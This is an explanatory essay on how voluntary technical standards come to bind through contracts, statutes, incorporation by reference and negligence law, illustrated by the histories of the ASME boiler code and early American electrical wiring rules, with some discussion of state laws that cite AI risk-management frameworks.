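# How voluntary technical standards become binding, and what that means for AI safety

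## What a technical standard is and how it can come to bind

A technical standard is a written specification for how a product, process or organisation should perform or be built, tested or run. Private organisations write most American standards, and publication alone does not oblige anyone to follow them. Yet many safety rules that now have the force of law, including those for boilers, wiring and buildings, began as voluntary standards, and American states have started to use guidance on artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way. A standard can become binding by several routes, which differ considerably in who may enforce it and in the consequences of a breach.

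### Standards, codes and the bodies that write them

A standards body is an organisation, usually private, whose committees write and revise standards. In *Introduction to Voluntary Codes and Standards*, a teaching guide for law schools, Coglianese (2022) counts more than 230 standards bodies in the United States accredited by the American National Standards Institute, which sets rules of procedure for them. They include the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), which publishes the main boiler code, and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA).

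*OMB Circular A-119* (2016), the Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies, reserves the term "voluntary consensus standard" for standards developed under rules on openness, balance of interests, due process and appeals. Consensus here means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity. At ASTM International, one of the largest standards bodies, a task group writes a draft that must win votes at each level up to the main committee. A member who votes no must give a technical reason in writing, and the committee can change the draft or find the objection unpersuasive.

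A model code is a set of rules written as a law, ready for states and cities to adopt. For example, the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, a private body that commissions boiler inspectors, publishes a model *Boiler and Pressure Vessel Safety Act* with blanks for the legislature's name. Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection, certification or audit that shows whether a product or organisation has met a standard. The term covers everything from an outside inspection to a supplier's own declaration.

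Standards also differ in what they require. Colorado's boiler statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires every power boiler to have at least one approved safety valve, which opens by itself when steam pressure passes a set limit. Boilers with over 500 square feet of water-heating surface must have two or more. This is a prescriptive rule because it specifies the part. The statute also has a performance rule, which fixes a result and leaves the design open. The valves must be able to discharge all the steam the boiler can make without letting the pressure rise more than six percent above the highest valve setting. A process standard sets out the steps an organisation should follow. Coglianese quotes one from ISO 14001, on environmental management: "The organization shall identify training needs."

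An inspector can count valves, but checking the six percent requirement takes a test under steam or a certified rating. Checking the training clause mostly means reading files, which may be in perfect order even at a badly run plant. The AI risk-management frameworks that states now cite are mainly process standards, like the training clause. They describe how an organisation should find, measure and handle the risks of its AI systems.

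### The valve in contracts, statutes and regulations

The simplest way to make a standard binding is by contract. A factory ordering a boiler can require in the purchase order that the maker build it to ASME's code, and an insurer can make compliance with the code a condition of cover. If the boiler arrives without the relief valve the code requires, the buyer can reject it or sue, and the insurer can refuse to cover it. A worker scalded by the boiler has signed neither contract and usually cannot enforce either.

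Courts hold parties to contract clauses that require a named technical standard. Coglianese describes *Cities Service v. Derby*, a 1987 dispute over a crude oil contract. The contract called for an independent inspector to measure the cargo by a named industry method, but the inspector departed from the method and the buyer got more oil than it paid for. The court held that such a departure voids the inspector's figure, even where the contract makes that figure final.

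A legislature or city council can instead write the requirement into law, as Colorado did. The Iowa Legislature's *Safety valves* (2025), a rule for older boilers, has the same threshold of 500 square feet, which suggests that both drew on the engineers' code. The state now enforces the requirement. Under *Violation by owner or user* in the Colorado Revised Statutes, the attorney general or a district attorney prosecutes violations, a city attorney may also do so, and each violation is a separate petty offense. The owner of a boiler with no valve could also lose the use of it, which is probably a greater worry than the fine, because *Owner to report boilers*, in the same statutes, prohibits operating a boiler that has no valid inspection certificate or that a state inspector has condemned as unsafe. The Michigan Compiled Laws' *Operation of boiler* (2020) makes it a misdemeanor to run a boiler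 without a certificate, punishable by up to $500 or 60 days in jail, and each day counts as a new offense.

Incorporation by reference makes a standard part of a law or regulation by naming it instead of printing its text. The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the example of a state or locality that adopts a private electrical code. The Coast Guard does this for ships' boilers in *Power Boilers*, a part of the Code of Federal Regulations. The basic valve requirement there is to follow paragraphs PG-67 through PG-73 of ASME's code, which a shipowner has to look up in ASME's book. The Coast Guard also changes some of the rules it adopts, for instance by allowing cast iron only in a valve's caps and lifting bars. A marine inspector checks the valve's setting under steam pressure before sealing it, and only a marine inspector can put the Coast Guard's symbol on the boiler. By contrast,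 a state code in the Wisconsin Legislature's archive reprints ASME's valve paragraphs in full.

### Static and dynamic reference

Standards bodies keep revising their texts, so a lawmaker who names a standard has to decide which edition applies. A static reference adopts one dated edition. The Colorado Boiler Inspection Program (2017), for example, excluded "later amendments to or editions of the incorporated material". A dynamic reference adopts whichever edition is current. Minnesota's boiler statute refers to "the current edition of and addenda to the ASME Code" (Minnesota Department of Labor and Industry, 2017). Some states use both. The National Board's synopsis of state boiler laws lists Alabama as using the 2017 edition of ASME's code and the "Current Edition" of the National Board's own inspection code.

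Static references go out of date, and the Coast Guard needed a rulemaking, *Updates to Marine Engineering Standards* (Federal Register, 2024), to update its own. It now references the 2019 edition of the boiler code, which was still the edition in force in July 2026. Agencies accept this partly for legal reasons. *Incorporation by Reference* (Bremer, 2013) discusses prohibitions on dynamic incorporation among the obstacles to keeping references current.

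The objection to dynamic reference is that the legislature hands lawmaking to a private body that no voter chose. If ASME's committee changes the valve rule, then on a plain reading of the statute the duty of boiler owners in Minnesota changes too, though no legislator has looked at the new text. Courts have taken this objection seriously enough to read "current" against its natural meaning. The South Carolina Attorney General (1999) describes a Missouri decision about an ordinance that relied on "the most current edition" of a rabies compendium by a veterinarians' association. The court took the phrase to mean the edition current when the ordinance passed, because adopting future editions would be an unlawful delegation. That reading saved the ordinance but left its wording misleading to anyone who sensibly looked up the latest compendium.

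In *International Assn. of Plumbing etc. Officials v. California Building Stds. Com.* (1997), an association of plumbing officials argued that California had to adopt a mechanical code the association had jointly published. The California Court of Appeal rejected this argument because accepting it would have given a private organisation a veto over state regulation.

North American Safety Valve Industries bought new relief valves and reset some of them to its customers' specifications. Kansas had incorporated the 1983 edition of the National Board's inspection code, under which resetting by anyone but the manufacturer or an authorised assembler counts as "repair". A repaired valve needs a "VR" stamp, and only the National Board can authorise its use. The company had no authorisation, so Kansas inspectors rejected its valves. It sued, arguing that the state had given away its lawmaking power.

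The US District Court for the District of Kansas disagreed in *North Amer. Safety Valve Industries v. Wolgast* (1987). An amendment by the National Board would become Kansas law only after review by the secretary of administration and the attorney general, a public hearing, and a chance for the legislature to reject it. The judge acknowledged that the company might have had a case if those steps had applied only to the first adoption. He contrasted the Kansas process with the statute struck down in a 1919 Kansas decision, *State v. Crawford*, which had left the development of an electrical code entirely to a private body.

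This account seems right about who has the last word, since Kansas could overrule the National Board. It is less convincing about who decides in practice. The same opinion quotes the state boiler board, which advised deferring to the National Board on who was qualified to reset valves because the state's boiler section was small and training its own people would cost taxpayers money.

### Negligence and *The T.J. Hooper*

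A standard can also bind without a statute or regulation. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the defendant met the standard of care, meaning the level of caution it expects of a reasonable person or company. A published technical standard is convenient evidence of that level. Here the injured person enforces the standard by suing for damages. If a boiler with no relief valve explodes, the plaintiff's lawyer will want to show the jury ASME's code. Nevada's supreme court went further in a 1989 elevator case that Coglianese recounts, *M & R Investment Co. v. Anzalotti*. The trial judge had told jurors to presume that both the elevator's maker and its owner were negligent if a breach of an industry safety code had led to the plaintiff's injury, and the supreme court upheld that instruction.

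A company that follows the custom of its trade can still be held liable. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a decision by Judge Learned Hand for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *Hooper*, were each towing three coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank one barge from each tow. Four other tows had taken shelter at the Delaware Breakwater, partly because of a morning weather broadcast, and an evening broadcast had predicted worse weather. Neither tug's crew heard the broadcasts because the only radio receivers aboard, which were the masters' personal property, were out of order.

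Only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with receivers, so the owner could say that it had done no less than its competitors. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but held that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". He added, "Courts must in the end say what is required". A receiver cost little, worked reliably if maintained, and provided warnings that a tug towing half a mile of barges could not get any other way. The court held the tugs liable along with the barges, which were themselves unseaworthy.

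Hand did not strictly need so broad a rule, because he also found that the trade had no settled custom about receivers. Some tugs had them and some did not. But lawyers remember the broad rule that industry practice is evidence of due care but does not settle it, and that rule carries over to written standards. A boiler maker who fits the one valve the code requires may still lose in court if another cheap, reliable device would have prevented the explosion. Coglianese's other cases are consistent with this rule. In *McKinnon v. Skil Corp.* (1981), a federal appeals court let a power saw maker show that its saw met an industry standard, as "some evidence" of due care. Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld the exclusion of an ASME hoist standard in a strict liability case, where the maker's care was not in question.

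### Defenses, presumptions and disclosure

Legislatures can shift the law back in favour of companies that follow a standard. Coglianese notes that Kentucky and Indiana presume a product is free of defects if it conformed to the standards of its day. If a boiler maker proves that its valve conformed, the injured person must bring evidence to overcome the presumption. European Union product law has a similar rule, called the presumption of conformity, under which a product that meets a listed European standard counts as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.

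A law can encourage companies to follow a standard without requiring it. One way is to make compliance an affirmative defense, which defeats or limits liability if the defendant proves it. *Incentives or Obligations?*, Fryc's survey of state AI laws, gives the example of Texas, where a company has a defense if it complies with the AI risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or with another recognized framework. A Washington State bill would presume that a company following NIST's framework meets the bill's requirements. Under such laws, a company that ignores the standard breaks no rule but gives up some legal protection, which may be enough to persuade a firm that expects lawsuits to comply.

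The lightest route is a duty to disclose. California requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish whether, and how far, they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice, and New York has a similar duty. A similar boiler law would require the manufacturer to publish which valve standard it follows, if any. The state could act against a manufacturer that published nothing, but a truthful "none" would seem to comply, based on Fryc's account of the California duty. Fryc concludes that the AI frameworks are turning into "de facto legal requirements". That is plausible where courts use them to measure reasonable care, but exaggerated where the law requires only disclosure.

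### Capture, and why governments use private drafters anyway

Through most of these routes, the drafters' choices affect people who had no part in making them. A standard is captured when those it is meant to restrain control its drafting, interpretation or testing to their own advantage. A company can do this slowly by filling committee seats. Committee work takes time and travel money, which a large manufacturer can spare and a consumer group often cannot, and the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to consider whether fees and modes of participation keep out small firms and public interest groups. A company can act more quickly by signing up friendly members before a single vote. Funding is a less visible means of influence, since whoever pays for a committee's research or staff has some say in which questions it takes up.

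Control over a standard can also come after drafting, through interpreting its words, running the test or issuing the stamp. The Kansas valve company had a consent decree with ASME establishing that its resetting did not violate ASME's code. The decree did not help, because Kansas had also adopted the National Board's code, and the National Board controlled the stamp. Nothing in the opinion suggests that the National Board acted for its own gain, but a competitor in the same position could keep a rival's sound valves off the market without changing the standard.

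The usual safeguards deal mostly with how a standard is drafted. ASME affirms in the front matter of its *Rules for Construction of Power Boilers* (2013) that the committee that approved the code was balanced among the interests concerned. The federal definition of a consensus body bars any single interest from dominating decisions, but it requires appeals only on procedural grounds, so a member who loses on the engineering after a fair hearing has no further appeal under that definition.

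Defenders of private drafting usually say it brings expertise, speed and low cost. One of the Office of Management and Budget's stated goals is to spare the government the expense of developing its own standards, and the Kansas boiler board made the same argument, citing its small staff. Some of that expense shifts to the people who must comply, because standards bodies often fund themselves by selling them copies.

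*Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023), based on a workshop on older standards, reports that rulemaking at the federal workplace safety agency can take 10 to 12 years. Coglianese suggests that standards bodies may move faster than some agencies and so suit new technologies such as AI. They do have an advantage in writing standards quickly, but under a static reference a new edition becomes binding only when the agency adopts it, as the Coast Guard's 2019 boiler code shows.

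The claim about expertise is the hardest of these to answer. A legislature that wants a rule on relief valves needs people who know how these valves stick, corrode and fail, and many of those people work for companies that make, insure or run boilers.

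## Boilers: from explosions to a code in state law, 1838–1930s

Congress regulated steamboat boilers decades before any state set rules for building factory boilers. Under an act of 1838, steamboat owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months, and if a boiler burst, the courts presumed negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. The act did not specify a test for inspectors to apply. A second act, in 1852, added a yearly water-pressure test at one and a half times the working pressure, licences for engineers and pilots, and a board of supervising inspectors. Disasters continued, and in April 1865 three of the four boilers on the steamboat *Sultana* exploded near Memphis, killing more than 1,500 people, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*.

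Neither act covered boilers in mills or shoe factories. On land, insurers were the first to inspect boilers systematically. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered because it had to pay when one exploded. Its standards spread beyond its customers. Brennan notes in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* that the boiler makers' association adopted them in 1889.

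From 1866 to 1920, Hartford's inspectors made about 3.8 million internal inspections, found 603,683 dangerous defects and condemned 29,978 boilers, according to *A Century as a Jurisdiction*, a history by Cook, a safety engineer in California's boiler inspectorate. But Hartford's only real sanction was to refuse or cancel a policy, which had no effect on owners who had never wanted insurance. Robert Thurston, ASME's first president, assumed that every uninspected boiler was defective.

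### Brockton, 20 March 1905

At 7:50 on a Monday morning, a boiler exploded in R. B. Grover & Company's shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The boiler shot up through the four-storey wooden building, tore through the engineer's house next door and lodged in another house a hundred feet beyond. The factory collapsed, trapping workers between the floors, and gas from broken pipes fed a fire. Pierce's *History of the Brockton Relief Fund*, approved by the fund's trustees in 1907, names 58 dead, of whom 56 died in the fire and two died of their injuries within days.

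Later accounts disagree on the details. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* dates the explosion to Friday 10 March. Pierce gives Monday 20 March, and the city buried its unidentified dead that Thursday, the 23rd, so the later date is right. Hartford's journal counted 117 injured, while the Sun Journal gives about 150. Pierce reports about fifty people seriously hurt and lists all 156 cases in which the fund gave temporary aid. Roughly 120 of those entries describe an injury or nervous shock, and nearly all the others describe only the loss of clothes, tools or a house. That supports the figure of 117, and the higher number may have come from counting every case on the list.

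Insurers had inspected and covered the boiler since E. Kendall & Sons built it in 1891. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's journal *The Locomotive* the month after the explosion, reports that an inspector examined the inside of the boiler on 28 December 1904 and pronounced it perfectly safe. The boiler then stood idle until the day before the explosion.

Low water was the usual suspected cause, because it lets the metal overheat. Massachusetts law required a fusible plug, a piece of soft metal that melts if the water drops too far, and searchers found this boiler's plug unmelted. The Locomotive blamed the seam instead. A boiler shell is steel plate rolled into a cylinder, and in a lap seam one edge of the plate overlaps the other, with rivets through both. The overlap keeps the shell from being truly round, so the plate flexes there as the pressure rises and falls.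 A crack can start on the inner faces, where the two plates touch, and run deep along the seam before it breaks through anywhere. Until then it does not leak, and nobody can see it from either side.

Hartford had an obvious interest in concluding that no inspector could have found the crack, but five boiler experts at the inquest, two of them state inspectors, agreed that no known test would reveal one. The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and put the moral blame on "the man who devised this particular type of boiler". If the experts were right, more inspections of the same kind would not have saved the factory, and the remedy had to be a rule about how to build boilers.

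### Massachusetts writes rules, and so do its neighbours

The Massachusetts District Police already had a boiler inspection department under an act of 1895, but the state had no construction rules for boilers. After Brockton, it created a five-man Board of Boiler Rules to write them. The board issued its rules in 1907 and 1908. They were brief. According to ASME's history, they included a limit of 25 pounds per square inch (psi) on cast-iron boilers and requirements for plugs and rivets. (The same history credits ASME with assembling the board, but the board was a state body.) Massachusetts House of Representatives' *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return* (1907) was a bill to make insurers report every inspection of an insured boiler to the police.

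Massachusetts statutes still leave the writing of boiler rules to a board. Under Massachusetts General Court's *Duties of board of boiler rules*, the rules have "the force of law" once the state fire marshal files them with the secretary of state. The board may adopt the rules of "a recognized engineering organization" instead of writing its own. Massachusetts General Court's *Board of boiler rules* gives the chair to a state inspector and the other four seats to an operating engineer and one representative each of boiler users, manufacturers and insurers. The regulated trade therefore has one vote in five on the body that makes the law. A 1925 bill in the Maine Legislature proposed the same five seats.

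Ohio and then Michigan wrote their own codes. Boilers could be used in each of these states only if they met that state's rules, so a manufacturer selling across state lines had to build and stamp its boilers to satisfy each state's rules. C. E. Gorton, chairman of the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, often described a boiler that carried 22 stamps and would have needed an extension to fit two more.

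The push for the ASME code came partly from manufacturers, who wanted uniform rules before the Brockton explosion. *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* (Meier, 1903) reports that in January 1903 the American Boiler Manufacturers' Association's committee on a "Uniform Boiler Specification" met the federal steamboat inspectors to urge a revision of their rules. Brockton gave states a reason to regulate boiler construction, and once several had done so in different ways, manufacturers had a much stronger commercial reason to want a single code.

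### Who wrote the 1914 code

Colonel Edward D. Meier, who wrote that 1903 report, was president of ASME in 1911 when he proposed a boiler code. He was also president of the Heine Boiler Company and, as ASME acknowledges, active in the manufacturers' association, and he brought the makers' case for uniform rules. The committee's chairman, John A. Stevens, was a consulting engineer who had helped write binding rules for boiler makers as a member of the Massachusetts board.

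The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprints the code and lists the people who worked on it. The committee, appointed in September 1911, submitted its final report in February 1915, after Meier's death. It had 17 outside advisers, each listed with the interest he represented, and all of them approved the rules. Eight represented manufacturers' associations or particular types of boiler, four came from ASME's railroad subcommittee, and two represented boiler users. Insurance, engineering education and consulting engineers had one representative each. Nobody represented the people who worked beside boilers.

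The committee also consulted suppliers on materials. According to a footnote in the boiler plate specification, the steel makers' association, the boiler manufacturers' association and others approved the specification "in its modified form" in October 1914, after a conference with the committee the month before. The tube manufacturers approved the tube specification. The committee said in its covering letter that it had tried to avoid "undue hardship by departing too widely from present practice".

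This looks like capture, and some contemporaries thought it was. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 accusing it of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company. Other makers objected to limits on steam pressure, and railroad managers wanted separate inspection requirements. ASME's history reports Parker's charge without giving his evidence, so it is hard to tell how much of it was a competitor's grievance. The code outlawed a cheap and common way of building large boilers, which is some evidence against the charge that the makers wrote whatever suited them.

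### What the code required

ASME's *Report of the committee to formulate standard specifications* (1914) is 114 pages long. The first part covers new boilers, with separate rules for power boilers and low-pressure heating boilers. A much shorter second part covers boilers already in use, and an appendix gives the calculations. Much of the text is prescriptive, down to the thickness of tubes and the number of threads on a pipe. It also has performance rules, including the six percent rule for safety valves that is now in Colorado's statute.

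To prevent another explosion like the one in Brockton, paragraph 187 required a butt joint with two straps for the lengthwise seam of any new power boiler with a shell more than 36 inches across. In this joint, the plates meet edge to edge, and steel strips inside and outside are riveted across the seam, so the shell stays round and no plate overlaps another. Smaller shells could still have lap seams, but only up to 100 psi. The Grover boiler was 72 inches across and had lap seams, so it would not have met the 1914 code.

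Jim Templin, a steam enthusiast replying to a forum reprint of The Locomotive's article, argues that the cracks came not from the lap seam itself but from punching rivet holes, which hardens the steel around them. He adds that boiler makers had largely given up plain punching by the 1890s. If he is right, the code banned the seam when the fault lay in the workmanship. Templin also suggests a practical reason for banning the seam anyway, which is that an inspector can see whether a finished boiler has straps but has little chance of learning how somebody made the holes 20 years earlier.

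### The pressure rule

The code's central calculation sets the highest pressure at which an owner may run a boiler:

P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)

Here TS is the tensile strength of the plate in psi, t its thickness in inches, E the efficiency of the lengthwise joint, R the inside radius in inches and FS the factor of safety. Paragraph 180 of the 1914 text gives these definitions and sets FS at 5 for new boilers. The same formula is still in force in Iowa for older boilers (Iowa Legislature, 2025).

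The formula comes from balancing the forces on the two lengthwise halves of the cylinder. On each inch of length, steam at pressure P pushes the halves apart with a force of P × 2R, and two walls of thickness t hold them together, so the stress in each wall is PR/t. The shell fails at its weakest line, normally the riveted seam, when that stress reaches TS × E. The bursting pressure is therefore TS × t × E / R, and the code allows a fifth of it.

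A boiler shell made of half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 psi, a joint efficiency of 0.85 and a radius of 30 inches should burst at about 779 psi, so the permitted pressure is a fifth of that, about 156 psi. The code lets the seams that run around the boiler be half as strong as the lengthwise seam because the shell's geometry puts half as much stress on them.

Joint efficiency is the strength of a riveted seam divided by that of solid plate. The appendix shows how to calculate it, using the example of a lap joint in quarter-inch plate with a single row of rivets 1.625 inches apart, in holes 0.6875 inches wide. A solid strip of plate 1.625 inches wide would hold 22,343 pounds. In the joint, the steel left between the holes would tear at 12,890 pounds, the rivet would shear at 16,332, and the plate in front of the rivet would crush at 16,328. The joint's efficiency is the lowest of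 these three figures divided by the strength of the solid strip, or about 58 percent. The code's example of a butt joint with two rows of rivets reaches 82 percent. New York State's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* contains matching worked examples.

An inspector can check almost every term without trusting the owner:

- **Strength:** the steel maker had to stamp the minimum tensile strength on each shell plate, and the boiler maker had to leave at least one stamp visible. If the strength of an old steel shell is unknown, the inspector uses 55,000 psi.
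- **Thickness, radius and joint:** these come from measuring the plate, the shell and the rivets.
- **Factor of safety:** it is a number in the rules. For an old boiler it depends on the type of joint, the boiler's age and whether it is second-hand.

The inspector can then compare the result with the safety valve's setting and with the reading on a test gauge. The code required a fitting for this gauge. A new boiler also had to pass a water-pressure test at one and a half times the permitted pressure, the same ratio as in the 1852 act, so the boiler in the example above would be tested at 234 psi.

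But the arithmetic assumes sound steel. The Grover boiler had 3/8-inch plate, a radius of 36 inches and double-riveted lap seams. If its plate had a strength of 55,000 psi and its seams were 74 percent efficient, like the code's example of such a joint, it should have burst only at about 424 psi. Using the safety factor of 4.75 that California later applied to lap-seam boilers of its age, an inspector could have measured everything correctly and certified it for 89 psi despite the hidden crack. The code forbade any pressure on a boiler with a crack along the lengthwise seam, but only once someone had found the crack. For new boilers, the protection against another Brockton came from the ban on large lap seams.

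### From ASME's book to state law

Manufacturers backed the American Uniform Boiler Law Society's campaign to get every state to adopt ASME's text. Gorton, the society's chairman, who told the story of the 22 stamps, had advised on the 1914 code as a representative of makers of steel heating boilers.

California shows how adoption worked. The legislature had given its Industrial Accident Commission the power to issue binding safety orders and to appoint unpaid advisers. The commission set up subcommittees in San Francisco and Los Angeles, with a broader membership than ASME's. They included boiler makers, Standard Oil, an electric company, two insurers, city officials and several unions of boilermakers, firemen and operating engineers. Hartford had a seat on both subcommittees. The draft made the 1914 edition "a part of these Orders", a static reference, and reprinted the whole text so that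 an owner could read the law in one place. California's changes to the code applied only to existing boilers. Public hearings in the autumn of 1916 changed little, and the orders took effect on 1 January 1917.

The only objection Cook records came from western boiler makers, who feared that a national code would let eastern companies dominate their market. But he reports that the leading California manufacturer built more boilers in the three years after adoption than in the previous ten, at 30 percent lower cost. One company's output is weak evidence, especially since those three years included the industrial boom of the First World War, but it does show that the code did not ruin that manufacturer.

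The draft orders also show how valuable the ASME stamp was. A new boiler without it could enter service only after a joint inspection by the commission and a second certified inspector, and it had to have a safety factor of at least 6. For the half-inch shell above, that lowers the permitted pressure from 156 psi to 130, so the buyer gets less steam pressure for the money from an equally strong boiler. As in the Kansas valve case, the stamp gave ASME power over the trade, and that power became an issue in a 1970 federal suit against it.

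Insurers still did much of the inspecting. California exempted insured boilers from the state's yearly inspection if the insurer's inspectors passed a state examination and sent in their reports within 21 days. The insurer also had to tell the commission whenever it refused or cancelled cover, and why. That partly closed the gap in Hartford's old system, because the state now learned when an owner lost his insurance.

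A common code did not help much if every state insisted on using its own inspector. In 1919 chief inspectors formed the National Board so that jurisdictions could accept boilers passed by each other's inspectors. Its first members were eight states, six cities and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. By 1925 California required its inspectors to score 75 percent on the National Board's examination. The National Board also gave the states a way to take part in drafting the code. According to the foreword to the 1943 edition of ASME's *Code for Unfired Pressure Vessels*, each state that had adopted the code could name a representative to a conference committee.

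State rules were more uniform for new boilers than for old ones. Cook's comparison of the 1921 rules shows that seven states used the ASME code for new boilers, all with a safety factor of 5. Massachusetts, where this rulemaking began, still applied its own rules but used the same factor. For a lap-seam boiler more than 20 years old, the minimum factor was 4.5 in Ohio, 5.5 in New York and 6 in Massachusetts. A shell like the Grover boiler's could therefore run at up to 94 psi in Ohio, 77 in New York and 71 in Massachusetts. Manufacturers had little to gain from uniform rules for boilers they had already sold, which may be why nobody campaigned as hard for those rules.

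Adoption took much longer than the campaigners had hoped. A 1957 bill in the Maine Legislature would have made the state's rules follow the ASME code and its amendments "as nearly as practicable", and in 2005 the National Board's *Bulletin* reported on a new boiler law in South Carolina. By the early 2000s, according to ASME, 49 of the 50 states had adopted at least part of the code. The text had also become less convenient to consult. When California revised its orders in 1925, it stopped reprinting the code and referred owners to a special edition that cost $1.30 plus postage.

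### Did the code reduce explosions?

Boiler explosions were common before the code. ASME's history lists 159 in 1880 and more than 2,000 over the society's first decade. It also puts the number of boilers in service in 1890 at about 100,000, which suggests that very roughly one boiler in 500 exploded each year. In the early 1900s, by Cook's figures, 300 to 400 violent explosions a year killed 400 to 500 people and injured 700 to 800. He separately counts 13,000 to 14,000 "serious boiler accidents" a year, so any trend depends heavily on how an explosion is defined.

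ASME's history of the code calls the safety record of boilers built to it "outstanding," but neither it nor Cook gives a count of explosions or deaths after adoption, so the comparison with the years before the code is incomplete. Explosions on the scale of the 1900s did stop being a normal part of American industrial life, but these histories cannot show how fast that happened or how much of it was due to the code.

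Even a good series of yearly counts would not show whether the code reduced explosions, because too much else changed at the same time. Steel had improved before 1914, and the code's plate specification closely followed one that the American Society for Testing Materials already had. Factories were also replacing steam engines with electric motors, many of them powered from a central station. Each factory that shut down its boiler house removed a boiler that could explode and moved its workers away from the danger, whatever the code required. For that reason alone, explosions per thousand boilers would be a more useful measure than explosions per year.

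Inspection is the hardest factor to separate from the code. California brought in the construction code, yearly inspections and examinations for inspectors on the same day, so a fall in explosions there after 1917 could be due to any of them. Inspection was certainly still needed in 1920, when Hartford's inspectors found 23,063 dangerous defects, according to Cook. That was about 11 percent of all the defects they found that year, the same share as over the company's whole history. Most boilers in 1920 were probably older than the code, and even a boiler built to the code could corrode.

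These changes would all make the code look more effective than it was. Rising steam pressure would have the opposite effect. A typical engine ran on steam at 30 psi in 1850 and 80 psi in 1890, and the code's formula allowed much higher pressures in well-built boilers. Even keeping the number of explosions steady as pressures rose would have been an achievement.

Because states adopted the code in different years, researchers could in principle run a better test by comparing explosions per thousand boilers in an early adopter such as Ohio with those in a state that had no code, counting stamped boilers separately from old ones. Without such a study, the best evidence for the code is how one particular boiler failed. If the inquest was right about Brockton, a large boiler with a lap seam could kill 58 people less than three months after a competent inspector had passed it. Manufacturers who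 followed the code stopped building large boilers with lap seams.

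## Electrical wiring: a code written by insurers and industry, 1881–1930s

In October 1881, the year before Edison's first generating station opened in lower Manhattan, the New York Board of Fire Underwriters called for rules on electric lighting. Its members were insurers who would have to pay if a hot wire started a fire. They wanted each wire to have 50 percent more conductivity than its lamps needed, because a thicker wire has less resistance and heats up less. They also wanted two coats of approved insulation and a shut-off where the supply entered the building. Anyone who wanted electric light had to apply for permission.

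Insurers of textile mills had the same worry and wrote their own rules. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021), by a former secretary of the electrical code committee, reports electrical fires in 23 of the 65 New England mills that the Associated Factory Mutual companies insured. Earley does not date the count, so it may not have prompted the New York rules.

No statute required anyone to follow these rules, but insurers were soon inspecting wiring. In his *Letter from Thomas Alva Edison to New York Board of Fire Underwriters* of May 1883, Edison asked for a copy of the form the board wrote "when passing any wiring done by Electric light Companies".

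### How one code became several

The companies that sold electric light nearly got a single national code in 1890. Their trade body, the National Electric Light Association, met 14 insurance organisations and several large manufacturers at Cape May, New Jersey. The groups formed a joint bureau, whose subcommittee wrote a code that insurers' associations across the country accepted. But the bureau's president, an insurance man, never called another meeting. William Brophy of the lighting association complained six years later that this had shut the electrical companies out of every revision since.

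Different groups then amended the rules separately. Earley counts five incompatible codes in the United States by 1896, but the minutes of the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules, held that March, suggest that the five sets of rules delegates received were three American codes and two English ones. The American codes came from the lighting association, the Factory Mutuals and the National Board of Fire Underwriters, an insurers' association unrelated to the boiler inspectors' National Board. Pittsburgh also had a manual, and the conference chairman said that five separate bureaus were judging electrical work in New York City alone.

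"Incompatible" is also a little strong, since a man who had worked on the 1890 code told the conference that the later codes grew out of it. But some of the current limits did conflict. For the thickest wire in the standard gauge, No. 0000, the lighting association and the mill insurers allowed 175 amperes, and the National Board of Fire Underwriters allowed 218. A contractor who loaded a wire to the National Board's limit could fail a mill insurer's inspection.

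Arthur Kennelly, a consulting engineer whose measurements were the basis for the lower limit, explained why the two differed. The lower limit, 175 amperes, let a wire warm to about 18°F above its surroundings, following a London rule of 1888. The higher limit, 218 amperes, allowed a rise of about 25°F. The heat produced in a wire grows with the square of the current, so the higher limit produced about 55 percent more heat. Kennelly thought a wire would not cause a fire if a person could keep a hand on it. On an 86°F summer day, that allowed a rise of 36°F, so both limits left a margin. But the codes printed the currents without temperatures or reasons, so a reader could not tell why they disagreed.

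### The conference of March 1896

The lighting association called the conference, although Earley credits Francis Crocker, a Columbia professor. It met for two days at ASME's headquarters in New York. The minutes list 22 men, one of them twice, which may be why Earley counts 23. Five came for the lighting association, four for fire insurers, three for General Electric and Westinghouse, and three for telegraph and telephone companies. The others included delegates from the electrical engineers' institute, the architects' institute, the street railways and Pittsburgh's inspection bureau. Nobody represented tenants or the workers who installed the wiring.

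The organisers worried about capture. The chairman, William Hammer, said that some people had objected to inviting certain organisations because they might have "some axe to grind" and try to dominate the meeting. A committee recommended that the permanent body that was to follow let manufacturers attend and speak but not vote on rules. The architects' delegate, Alfred Stone, said that a manufacturers' representative on the committee was perhaps the strongest supporter of this restriction. But manufacturers could vote by 1980, when makers of steel conduit packed an NFPA meeting to keep plastic conduit out of the code.

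The conference gave the drafting to seven men, none of them from a manufacturer. Three represented insurers, and the other four represented electrical engineers, architects, street railways and lighting companies. The chairman had suggested that one delegate could represent both the National Board of Fire Underwriters and the Underwriters' National Electric Association, because the association was made up of the board's inspectors and employees. William Merrill, the board's delegate, asked for a separate seat for the association and got it.

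The delegates went through the existing rules clause by clause while the drafters listened. Brophy objected that one rule recommended a particular brand of tubing. Stone complained that the rules on concealed wiring tied architects to "two or three patented articles" and made the work almost prohibitively expensive. Most speakers thought insulated wire in a smooth iron pipe would be safe enough. Merrill was less sure, because inspectors could not easily check that a pipe was smooth inside, and because the insurers had recorded more burn-outs from current leaking to grounded metal than from any other cause.

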